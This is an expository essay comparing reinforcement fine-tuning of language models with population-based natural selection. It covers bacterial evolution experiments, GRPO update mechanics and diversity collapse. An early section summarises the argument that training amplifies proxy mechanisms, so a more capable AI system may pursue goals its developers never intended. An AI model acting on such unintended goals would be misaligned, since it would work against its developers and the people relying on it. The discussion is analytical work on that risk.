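# Single-lineage training versus population-based natural selection

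## What a population adds to selection

Over generations, natural selection makes traits that help their bearers leave offspring more common in a population, and other traits rarer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, developers take an AI model that has already learned from a large body of text, score its outputs on some task, and adjust it so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. Both processes improve something by trial and scoring, without anyone writing down the solution in advance, and people who think about the future of AI often reason from one to the other. But a population has many members, which compete, diverge and sometimes coexist for a very long time, while fine-tuning usually adjusts one set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output.

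Here, a lineage is a line of descent in which each member is a changed copy of the one before it. Single-lineage training repeatedly updates one set of weights, with no competing sets. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, describe it as the usual practice in reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, where researchers fix the settings, train one model, and revise the settings for the next run. The reason, according to Quintin Pope in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is that training a single big model is the best way known to get capability from a given amount of computing power. He considers splitting that computing power across millions of separate runs a waste.

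### The evolution argument

The comparison with natural selection matters most to an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection shaped our ancestors by a single standard, how well they passed on their genes. It produced people who want other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship, because those wants went together with survival and children in the ancestral environment. Technology later let people satisfy their wants in ways that no longer served that standard. People invented sweeteners with no nutritional value, and when sperm and egg banks offered some of them hundreds of offspring, few took up the offer, as Yudkowsky and Soares remark in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page on the book's website. They expect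 the same of AI. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page there, they argue that training amplifies whatever internal mechanisms happen to score well, and that a more capable system driven by those mechanisms may pursue something its developers never intended.

This form of the argument involves no population. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases its core as a claim about minds in general. If we know only that selection or training on data produced a mind, we can infer little about what it will want outside the conditions that produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trouble from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology.

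Some of their examples, however, depend on a population. AI Frontiers (2025), in its *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, lists the peacock's tail among the traits that nobody could have foreseen, since it makes the bird easier for predators to see and makes escape harder. The tail would only be a disadvantage to a solitary peacock. It helps males reproduce because peahens choose among them, so its benefit depends on what the other birds look like and what they prefer. Friendship is similar. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that empathy began as a way for competing hominids to model one another and tell friends from traitors, and they call friendship a distant echo of the need for allies in a tribe.

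*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* also accepts that current AI training has no counterpart to a population's effect on selection. A model in training has no tribe and does not need a mate to propagate. The paper puts more emphasis on the difference in channel size. Natural selection had to fit everything it found into about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter of the model directly. That difference would remain if developers trained a thousand competing models instead of one, so it is separate from the absence of a population.

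The lack of a population in single-lineage training could therefore be an advantage or a disadvantage. Rivalry and mate choice may be part of why human motives strayed so far from reproduction, or part of why they came out as kind as they did. Single-lineage training would accordingly lack a cause of straying or a cause of kindness. Deciding which requires a clearer idea of what populations do that one lineage cannot.

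### How natural selection works

Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Biologists usually credit this list of conditions to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels as an example. Some ancestral squirrels had a slight impulse to hide nuts and others did not. The impulse ran in families, and squirrels that had it were slightly more likely to survive the winter and breed in the spring. After enough generations, nearly every squirrel hid nuts. The make-up of the population changes without any individual squirrel having to change or understand winter.

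Biologists call the expected reproductive success of a type its fitness. They use expected rather than actual success because chance also affects which individuals breed. For example, a hawk may kill a well-adapted squirrel before it reproduces. When chance alone changes the proportions of types from one generation to the next, biologists call the change drift.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. The essay *the selfish machine* uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's way of ranking cases from textbook examples to marginal ones, by criteria such as how faithfully the members copy themselves and how abruptly a small change alters their fitness. Computer viruses are near the marginal end because, although the most infectious ones spread, many do not mutate. Likewise, a group of AI models may copy and vary just enough to count as evolving but still lack most of what makes biological populations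 interesting.

### How reinforcement fine-tuning works

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a short loop. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and samples one or more responses. The responses differ because the model produces probabilities over possible next words and picks among them partly at random. A scoring rule then assigns each response a number, the reward, which for a mathematics problem may be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. An algorithm calculates which direction to nudge each weight to make high-reward responses more probable, then applies the nudges. The altered model produces the next round of responses.

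Developers rarely optimize the reward alone. Clay and colleagues define the objective as the average of r/c − D, where r is the reward, D measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model (usually the starting model), and c sets the balance between the two. The penalty D keeps the model fluent and discourages it from exploiting flaws in the scoring rule. Because of this penalty, fine-tuning mostly shifts probability among outputs the model could already produce.

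Clay and colleagues tested how strong that limit is by rewarding models only for producing one particular film quotation in full. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the line about 3.5% of the time, learned to do so reliably after some 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. When the reward instead gives partial credit for coming close, training can succeed even from a negligible starting probability. Similarly, natural selection can only spread a variant that has arisen, and it reaches distant variants most easily when the intermediate steps also improve fitness.

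The likeness extends to the algebra. If a type has share q of the population and fitness w relative to the average, its share in the next generation is q times w. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) treats this formula as common to natural selection and learning, including Bayesian learning, in which a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it predicted the data better than its rivals did. One can describe fine-tuning in the same terms, with responses as the types and their probabilities as the shares.

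### Many outputs, one model

When a model answers a prompt sixteen times during fine-tuning, all sixteen answers come from the same weights, and none has weights of its own to pass on. The answers therefore don't form a population, even though they vary, some gain at the expense of others, and some training algorithms score each answer relative to the rest of its batch. The update changes the one set of weights that produced them all. If a rare but promising approach appears in one answer and the update happens to make it less likely, no other set of weights preserves it. Because all of the model's behaviours depend on the same weights, training on one kind of problem can also change how it handles another.

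Each model in a population has its own weights, so training one leaves the others unchanged. A mediocre model keeps whatever is distinctive about it until someone deletes or overwrites it. Xu and colleagues use separate quantities for training and selection. Reward scores a single response and drives the updates within each model. Fitness is a whole model's score on a set of held-out problems, and it helps determine which models the others copy.

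Several models form something like an evolving population only if their lineages affect one another during training, whether by competing for places, copying from one another or serving as one another's opponents. As a baseline for their method, Xu and colleagues ran eight independent trainings from the same starting model with different random seeds. The eight lineages may well drift apart, but the success of one does not affect the others. A researcher who keeps the best of the eight at the end adds one round of selection.

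### Four dynamics

Once lineages do affect one another, four things become possible that matter for the rest of the comparison.

Selection is frequency-dependent when the fitness of a type depends on how common it and its rivals are. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, define the negative form as a fall in each individual's fitness as its type becomes relatively more abundant. They suspect that it is widespread in nature, though hard to identify. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* gives the example of predators, which can form a mental picture of their most common prey and hunt by it, so prey that look unusual are more likely to escape. Common types can also have the advantage. Where predators learn from experience that a bright pattern means poison, a common pattern protects its wearers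 and a rare one does not. This positive frequency-dependent selection removes variety.

Speciation is the splitting of one lineage into groups that no longer mix their inherited material. Horses and donkeys descend from a common ancestor and can still mate, but their offspring, mules, are almost always sterile, so genes no longer pass between the two. Speciation lets a population develop incompatible solutions at once. If there are two good ways to survive and every compromise between them is worse, part of the population can adapt to each. A single set of weights has to adopt one solution or encode both, unless someone copies it and trains the copies separately.

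Competition between lineages means that one lineage grows at another's expense because both draw on a limited resource, such as food, territory or mates. For example, male lions, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note, routinely kill other males' cubs and so have more of their own. The limited resource can also be computing hardware. If a laboratory has enough computers for only eight models, each added copy of the best one replaces another model.

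Maintained diversity is variety that selection preserves. At any given moment, it can look identical to variety that selection and chance have not yet removed. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* starts from the premise that directional selection (steady pressure in favour of one type) and drift should both wear diversity away, so lasting variety needs an explanation. The immune genes known as the MHC are a well-studied example. Parasites adapt to the versions that most of their hosts carry, which gives hosts with rare versions an advantage. Hosts with two different versions may also do better than hosts with two alike. In the simulations of *MHC allele frequency distributions under parasite-driven selection*, which set a host population against 25 or 50 species of pathogen, the advantage of rarity dominated when both mechanisms operated together.

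Many snail populations contain several shell colours, but selection may not be what maintains them all. *What explains rare and conspicuous colours in a snail* cautions against invoking selection too quickly, because many natural populations are probably far from any equilibrium, and colonisation, expansion and chance can sustain an unstable mixture for a long time. The same caution applies to a group of AI models that still differ from one another after a month of training.

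These dynamics overlap but are distinct. Negative frequency dependence can maintain diversity, but so can a habitat with several kinds of environment, each suited to a different type. Lineages can also compete without frequency dependence, in which case the fittest one replaces the others.

### A worked example

Two types are enough to see the difference. Let A make up a share p of the population and B the rest, and let w_A and w_B be their fitnesses. Each type contributes to the next generation in proportion to its share times its fitness, so the new share of A is

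p' = p w_A / (p w_A + (1 − p) w_B)

The denominator is the population's average fitness, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to one. We set w_B to 1 throughout.

Suppose first that A's fitness is always 1.05. The formula then multiplies the odds of A, p/(1 − p), by exactly 1.05 every generation. For A to go from 1% to 99% of the population, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 188 generations. B never quite reaches zero in the formula, but in a real population of limited size it soon disappears.

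If A's fitness is instead 1.10 − 0.20p, where p is A's share of the population, A does well when rare and badly when common. At a share of 10%, its fitness is 1.08 and it spreads. At 90%, its fitness is 0.92 and its share shrinks. At 50%, its fitness is 1, the same as B's, so its share stays the same.

| Share of A now | Next generation, A's fitness always 1.05 | Next generation, A's fitness 1.10 − 0.20p |
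|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

The even split under the second rule is stable. If the population moves slightly away from it, the gap shrinks by about 5% a generation, so both types persist as long as the rule holds and the population is large enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate either one. Under the first rule, A also passes through 50%, at around generation 94, and someone who counted the two types only then could easily mistake the even split for a lasting one.

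Average fitness also behaves differently under the two rules, and this bears more directly on the evolution argument. With a constant advantage, the average rises from about 1.00 to about 1.05 as A takes over, so it makes sense to say that selection improves the population by a fixed standard. With frequency dependence, the average peaks at 1.0125, when A makes up 25% of the population. A individuals still have a fitness of 1.05 at that point, higher than B's, so A keeps spreading. By the time A reaches 50%, the average has fallen back to 1.00, where it stood before A appeared, even though selection favoured the fitter type at every step.

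So "what selection was optimising for" can be less definite than it sounds. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human desires with a single training target, passing on genes. In the second case that description still fits each type taken separately, but which traits serve the target depends on what else is in the population, and no fixed score for the population keeps rising. The numbers are invented, so they show only that this can happen. Biologists still disagree about how much of the variety in nature arises this way.

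### What to ask of each case

The cases ahead range from bacteria in flasks to language models that anyone can download and modify, and the same four questions apply to each.

One can test whether a member's score depends on the others by changing its rivals, keeping the member itself the same, and scoring it again. A model's score on a fixed mathematics test stays the same whatever other models exist, but a chess program's record depends on which opponents it plays.

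Whether lineages can stop mixing depends on how inherited material passes between models. A separate branch has little time to form when weak models regularly receive the weights of strong ones, but it can keep diverging indefinitely if groups never copy from each other.

To tell whether lineages replace one another, one can check whether the winners take something limited from the losers, such as sugar in a flask, a slot on a computer cluster or users' attention.

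A good way to test whether anything protects variety is to make each type rare in turn and see whether it recovers. Counting types at one moment is not enough, as the even mixture at generation 94 shows. The test has to include both types because A grows from 10% under both rules. B recovers from 10% when A's fitness falls as A becomes more common, but declines further when A's advantage is constant.

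## Bacteria in the laboratory: diversity that selection itself creates

The test of making each type rare is hard to run on peacocks or snails, but bacteria suit it well. They go through several generations a day, and experimenters can freeze ancestors, revive them later and compete them against their descendants. If a population starts from a single cell, any inherited variation that appears afterwards must come from new mutations.

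### Twelve populations on one sugar

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one laboratory strain. According to *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, someone moves about 1% of each population every morning into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The cells multiply about a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, and growth stops until the next transfer. A hundredfold increase takes six to seven doublings, so a year covers roughly 2,400 generations. Lenski reports in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that the populations have now reached 75,000 generations.

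Lenski deliberately kept the set-up simple. According to the BEACON Center, an evolution research centre, glucose is the only food so that cells cannot specialise on different foods, and its concentration is low so that waste products do not build up. Waste matters because one strain can live on what another excretes, which biologists call cross-feeding. Under these conditions, one would expect each strain that uses glucose better to replace the one before it.

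One population, Ara-2, departed from this at around generation 6,500. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* recounts that researchers noticed by accident that its cells grew into colonies of two sizes on agar plates. They named the two types L (large) and S (small). L grows faster on glucose, which is available early in the day. Fast-growing *E. coli* cells do not use glucose completely and excrete part of it as acetate. S makes better use of this acetate and survives better later in the day, once the glucose has gone.

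On this account, each type's success depends on how common the other is. If nearly every cell is L, the flask fills with acetate and few cells are good at using it, so a rare S cell does well. If nearly every cell is S, many cells compete for the acetate, while a rare L cell faces weak competition for the glucose.

S required more than one mutation. In *Epistasis and allele specificity in the emergence of a stable polymorphism*, Plucain and colleagues (2014) sequenced genomes from the two lineages and reconstructed the history of one. Three mutations together were enough to let S invade and then coexist with L. All three were in regulatory genes, which control the activity of other genes, and together they substantially changed the cell's metabolism. The exact versions of the genes also mattered, because the effect of each mutation depended on the others.

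### The invasion-when-rare test

In the laboratory, experimenters mix two types at a lopsided ratio, let them grow and count them again, once with each type as the rare one. A common measure of the rare type's fitness is

w = ln(x_end / x_start) / ln(y_end / y_start)

where x is the number of cells of the rare type and y the number of the common one. Suppose the rare type grows from 1,000 cells to 1,000,000 while the common type grows from 100,000 to 10,000,000. The first has multiplied by 1,000 and the second by 100, so w is 6.9/4.6, or 1.5, and the rare type's share has gone from about 1% to about 9%.

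If each type's relative fitness, w, is above 1 when it is rare, neither can eliminate the other, barring accidents. If only one type has w above 1 when rare, it will replace the other. If neither does, whichever type is common at the start will stay common. Biologists have competed L and S with each type starting as the rare one, and they attribute the coexistence to negative frequency-dependent selection.

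The two types have now shared a flask for most of the experiment. Both have kept evolving, and *Coexisting ecotypes* reports that in more than 14,000 generations no third strain arose that could replace them both.

*Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* describes an experiment that removed one type altogether. Researchers took an S clone from about generation 6,500 and grew twelve cultures of it without any L. After nine days, or some 60 generations, two of the twelve contained both large and small colonies, and DNA checks ruled out contamination. Pairs of types from samples more than 30,000 generations apart split again in similar ways. The new pairs differed from the old in how they survived without glucose, so the new type was not an exact replacement for the lost one. Still, the quick return of two types is hard to explain if the original diversity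 was only variation that selection had not yet removed.

### Coexistence and displacement in the other populations

Most of the populations diversified as Ara-2 did. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from all twelve populations every 500 generations. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that they found nine of the twelve had evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations.

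Two branches can coexist for a long time without frequency dependence. Cells that never exchange genes cannot combine their good mutations, so two branches with different improvements may stay about equally fit for a while, each catching up whenever the other gains. Biologists call this clonal interference. A reanalysis of the data, *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, finds that it explains the coexistence poorly. New mutations kept spreading to every member of a branch, yet in some populations neither branch took over the whole flask in more than 10,000 generations. With takeovers that frequent within branches, one branch should have displaced the other long before, unless something kept the losing branch from dying out. This argument from timing is weaker than an invasion test, but it applies to populations that nobody has studied as closely as Ara-2.

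The protection can also fail. Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015), in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, followed 42 mutations through frozen samples of another population, Ara-1, over its first 20,000 generations. For the most part, lineages competed and one after another swept through the population, often carrying several mutations at once. During this time, two branches coexisted for over 6,000 generations before one drove the other extinct. Frequency dependence delayed the extinction, but broke down as the winning branch accumulated further improvements. In the two-type formula, this means one type's fitness rises until it stays above its rival's whatever their shares of the population.

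Coexistence on a single sugar is common in Lenski's *E. coli* experiment, but nobody yet knows how common it is elsewhere. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* found no coexisting branches in any of the species it followed for up to about 3,000 generations. It also notes that new branches in Lenski's experiment took about 16,000 generations on average to appear, so the shorter experiment may have stopped too early. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* also questions how general stable coexistence is. Its evidence is harder to dismiss because, although 10,000 generations is still less than the *E. coli* average, the *E. coli* population Ara-2 had split well before then.

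### Still vials and shaken vials

Lenski's flasks are well mixed, so L and S have no separate places to live. In another experiment, diversity depended on spatial structure and evolved within days. Rainey and Travisano (1998), in *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*, used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that needs oxygen. They started each population from a single cell of a type that forms smooth colonies, in a small vial of rich broth. They left half of the vials still and shook the others.

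Within three days, the bacteria in the still vials had diversified into several types, and they stayed diverse for the rest of the ten-day experiment. The most common were the smooth ancestor and two new types, which Rainey and Travisano named the wrinkly spreader and the fuzzy spreader after the look of their colonies. The bacteria in the shaken vials showed no visible variety.

Rainey and Travisano next tested whether the variety would survive without the conditions that had produced it. They let ten populations diversify in still vials for a week, then used a sample of each to start two new populations, one in a still vial and one in a shaken one. Over the next two weeks, the still populations stayed diverse, while the shaken ones quickly lost most of their variety. When they later returned bacteria from shaken vials to still ones, diversity came back. Drift would not have produced such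 a consistent difference between the two sets of vials.

They then ran the invasion test on every pair of types, in both directions, starting with about 100 common cells for each rare one. A harmless genetic marker let them distinguish true invaders from look-alikes that had newly evolved from the common type. The rare type spread in five of the six contests, with median fitnesses between 1.46 and 2.20. The exception was the fuzzy spreader, which could not invade a population of wrinkly spreaders.

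The smooth type can coexist with either of the two newer types, but those two cannot coexist as a pair, because the wrinkly spreader can invade a population of the fuzzy spreader but not the reverse. Yet all three persist together in the still vials. Rainey and Travisano suggest that the fuzzy spreader depends on the balance between the other two. A type's survival may therefore depend on competition between other types, which tests on pairs alone would miss.

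The wrinkly spreader has an advantage when rare because its cells stick to one another and form a mat at the surface, where they get oxygen from the air and food from the broth. As the mat grows, it becomes too heavy to support itself and sinks. Biologists first thought that the fuzzy spreader lived at the airless bottom of the vial, but *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes a later finding that it forms rafts at the surface, which repeatedly collapse and form again.

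Other organisms can occupy the niches that a new type would need. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* (2025) reports that *P. fluorescens* diversifies more slowly when it shares its environment with *E. coli*. A lineage's opportunities to diversify therefore depend on the other species present as well as on the physical conditions in the vial.

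### Toxin producers, sensitive cells and resistant cells

Space can also preserve variety in a uniform environment by limiting which cells interact. Some strains of *E. coli* make colicins, toxins that kill other *E. coli*. A few of the producing cells burst and release the toxin, and the rest carry a protein that makes them immune. The toxin kills sensitive cells, but resistant cells survive because they have altered the surface proteins through which it enters. Those proteins also help take in nutrients, so resistance slows growth.

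The result is a cycle like rock–paper–scissors. Producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow producers because making toxin slows the producers' growth. In pairwise competition in liquid, resistant cells had a fitness of 0.59 relative to sensitive cells and 1.91 relative to producers.

Biologists put all three strains into three environments for a week, or about 66 generations. In the first, the bacteria grew on a plate. Each day the experimenters pressed the plate onto velvet, then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet to transfer a sample without disturbing the pattern of patches. In the second, the bacteria grew in a shaken flask. The third also used a plate, but the experimenters pressed it onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

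On the undisturbed plates, all three strains remained abundant. Photographs showed patches of resistant cells advancing on the producers while the producers advanced on the sensitive cells. In the flask and on the scrambled plates, the sensitive cells and the producers both fell below the level of detection, leaving only the resistant strain. Because the scrambled plates gave the same result as the flask, the survival of all three strains on the undisturbed plates can't be explained just by bacteria behaving differently on a surface than in liquid.

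In a simulation of the three strains, mixing breaks the cycle by spreading the producers everywhere, so they soon wipe out the sensitive cells. The resistant cells then outgrow the producers, because no sensitive cells are left to hold them back. When the strains meet only their neighbours, each local victory exposes the winner to the strain that beats it. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial communities, adds that rare producers seldom do well in mixed liquid. They bear the burden of making the toxin, but every cell that can survive it shares the space that the killing frees. On a surface, a small cluster of producers clears the ground around itself and takes it over.

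The experiment lasted only a week because the sensitive strain had begun to produce new resistant mutants, which might have changed the relations among the three strains. It shows that a cycle can preserve variety when encounters are local, but over a much shorter period than the coexistence in Ara-2.

### How bacteria change their own selection

Lenski's flasks start each day with the same broth, but within a few hours the cells have changed it by consuming glucose and releasing acetate. In the still *Pseudomonas* vials, *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* explains that oxygen becomes scarce below the surface because the first colonists use it up. This scarcity gives cells in the mat an advantage. Colicin producers make their surroundings deadly to some of their neighbours. In each case, the bacteria alter the conditions the experimenter set up, and so determine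 much of what selection then rewards.

An older experiment showed that diversity can arise without the daily cycle of plenty and famine that gives the early and late specialists in Lenski's flasks an advantage at different times of day. In *Evolution of Escherichia coli during Growth in a Constant Environment*, Helling, Vargas and Adams (1987) started populations from a single clone and grew them in continuous culture, in which fresh liquid constantly flows in and old liquid flows out, with glucose in short supply. After 765 generations, one population contained two common types and two rarer ones. When the researchers separated the strains and mixed them again, they recovered stable mixtures. The types differed in how fast they could grow and how they took up glucose, and what they excreted also played a part.

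This bears on what selection optimises for. In 1988 the task could have been described as "grow on glucose", and that would have remained a good description for most of what followed. But in Ara-2, some cells came to succeed at a second task that existed only because others were carrying out the first. A population gains new ways of succeeding only if its members alter the conditions that the others face. A fixed mathematics test never gains a second task like this, however many models train on it side by side.

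### What bacteria leave open about speciation

Whether L and S count as separate species depends on the definition. *Beware batch culture* uses the microbiologist Frederick Cohan's proposal that two groups of bacteria are distinct ecotypes if each forms its own branch of the family tree and has its own niche, and if a takeover within one group doesn't reduce the variety in the other. L and S fit this description well.

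Divergence among the bacteria in these experiments differs from the speciation that separated horses from donkeys, in which populations that had interbred stopped mixing. The bacteria reproduce by dividing, and each daughter cell inherits its genes from one parent, so their lineages never mixed.

In a sexual population, matings between L and S would keep breaking up the set of three mutations that made S successful, and offspring with only some of them might do poorly at both ways of life. The types could stay distinct only if such matings became rare or failed. Theorists regard frequency dependence as a precondition for this kind of split between organisms living in the same place, because without it the better type would replace the other before any barrier to mating could evolve. In Lenski's flasks, this precondition arose from a single strain growing on a single sugar, but the experiment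 cannot establish how often interbreeding organisms then split into separate species, or how long that takes.

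## Reinforcement learning on one set of weights

In Lenski's flasks, cells that grew on glucose produced a second food, and a second type of cell came to depend on it. This usually can't happen in reinforcement fine-tuning, because the developer fixes the problems and the scoring rule in advance and trains one model on them. The model's answers still compete with each other, explicitly so in one popular training method.

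### One update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to make a language model better at mathematics. Developers also use it to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

An update starts with a question. The current model writes a group of answers to it (64 in the case of *DeepSeekMath*), and a scoring rule gives each answer a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The result is the answer's advantage:

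advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers out of ten are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token (a word or part of a word) in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. It limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, and usually adds the penalty D for moving away from a reference model.

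An older method, PPO, predicts the expected reward with a second network about as large as the model. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward as the baseline instead. The group was designed for this purpose, not as a population.

### Competition between answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the advantage in GRPO depends only on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. If only one answer in ten is correct, its advantage is +3. If nine are correct, each gets only +0.33. Correct answers therefore earn more when fewer answers in the group are correct, but a correct answer earns nothing extra for using a rare method. Two correct answers in the same group always get the same advantage, even if one uses the model's most common method and the other a method it almost never tries. The group average plays the same role as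 average fitness in the two-type formula, where average fitness appears even when no type benefits from being rare.

When an answer outscores the others in its group, the algorithm adjusts the weights that produced the whole group. The answers have no weights of their own to pass on, so the competition is between outputs of a single lineage.

When the problems and rewards are fixed, a method earns no extra reward for being rare. A checker that awards 1 for the right final answer does so whether the model uses that method every time or once in a thousand attempts. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) contains a theorem showing that a model that always gives the same correct solution and a model that spreads its answers evenly over every correct solution both achieve the maximum possible reward. The mixture of correct solutions therefore depends on the details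 of training, not on the objective.

### Two methods that score the same

A small example shows the effect those details can have. Suppose a model responds to a problem with correct method A 30% of the time, equally correct method B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 60%. The model has a raw score, or logit, for each of these three behaviours. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so adding a fixed amount to one logit multiplies that behaviour's odds by a fixed factor.

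*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the effect of a single sample. If the model samples a behaviour with probability p, that behaviour's logit changes by (1 − p) times the advantage, and every other logit changes by minus its own probability times the advantage. Averaging over everything the model might sample gives an expected change of

p × (reward − mean reward)

for each behaviour, at a step size of 1. This version leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would only make all three changes larger by the same factor.

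| | Method A | Method B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus the mean of 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Expected logit change | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| Probability after | 38% | 11% | 50% |

The model uses both correct methods more often after the update, but A gains more than B. The update multiplies the ratio of A to B by e^0.12, raising it from 3.0 to about 3.4. Repeating the calculation shows that B rises to nearly 13% after three updates and then declines. After ten, the model uses A 83% of the time and B just over 9%, a ratio of about 8.7. The model is then right 92% of the time, so a developer watching only accuracy would see steady improvement.

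A pulls ahead because the model samples it three times as often, so its logit receives three times as many nudges. Organisms of a common type also have more offspring in total, but if A and B were equally fit types in a large population, each would multiply by the same factor every generation and the ratio of A to B would stay at 3. By the time the two types together made up 92% of the population, A would have 69% and B 23%.

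The difference therefore comes from the update rule. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that another rule, the natural policy gradient, reproduces the standard equations for selection in a large population when applied to these logits. In the example, this rule would change the logits by +0.6, +0.6 and −0.4. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) explains how the two rules differ when they rely on samples. The population-like rule corrects for how often the model samples each behaviour, so a rare behaviour gets a larger update when it appears. This correction cancels out in the ordinary rule, and keeping it makes the updates noisier.

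The example is idealised. It gives each method its own logit and uses exact averages. A real model produces a method as a long string of tokens, using the same weights it uses for everything else, and learns from a handful of samples.

Theorists disagree about which idealisation is better. Lochab and colleagues derive the same widening gap as the example and confirm it in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where the output that starts out most probable ends up with nearly all the probability. When the correct outputs start equally probable, chance makes one more common in the early samples, and training amplifies that lead. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, instead assume that probabilities change as they would in a population. On that assumption, GRPO does not itself change the ratio of A to B, and variety disappears through random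 sampling, much as drift removes it from a small population.

Both accounts fail the test of making each type rare in turn. If B falls to 1%, training either pushes it down further or leaves its share to chance, and nothing brings it back. B also becomes harder to rescue, because at 1% it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight answers and earns no credit in the rest.

### What models lose during training

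Diversity collapse is the narrowing of a model's behaviour during training. Researchers often look for it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy.

The measure can fall while accuracy rises. For example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained version solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained version will solve only the first.

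Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than base models when each had one attempt per problem, but base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. As one training run progressed, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 kept falling.

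With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had answered 25 such questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where guesswork would almost never pass a full set of tests. The trained model's lower randomness did not fully explain the gap. When the researchers raised the randomness of its sampling to match the base model's, it improved slightly but still did worse.

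*DeepSeekMath* had already reported a milder version of this result, in which reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the majority answer across samples but did not improve pass@k.

It is less clear how far the finding extends. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would eventually overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposing position that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base if training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. That would fit with the film-quotation experiment, in which partial credit let a model reach an output it had almost no chance of producing at the start. The limit may therefore come from the usual practice of giving all-or-nothing rewards on a fixed list of problems, rather than from reinforcement learning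 itself.

Later experiments also gave mixed results. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports models' best scores from 30 attempts. On a maze task, the model scored 0.71 before GRPO training and 0.43 after it. On multi-step reading questions, it scored 0.42 before training and 0.73 after, and training also raised scores on the logic and tool-use tasks. The untrained models might catch up on those tasks with more than 30 attempts, but a developer limited to 30 would still do better with the trained model.

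Pass@k also fails to detect B's decline relative to A in the three-behaviour example. It improves on that problem because the total probability of a correct answer rises. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proposes measuring the probability that two correct answers use different methods, which would detect the decline. In the example, this probability falls from 0.375 to about 0.18 after ten updates. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and several sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, neither accuracy nor model size reliably predicted this kind of variety, so a developer can't reliably infer from test scores whether a strong model has one good method or many.

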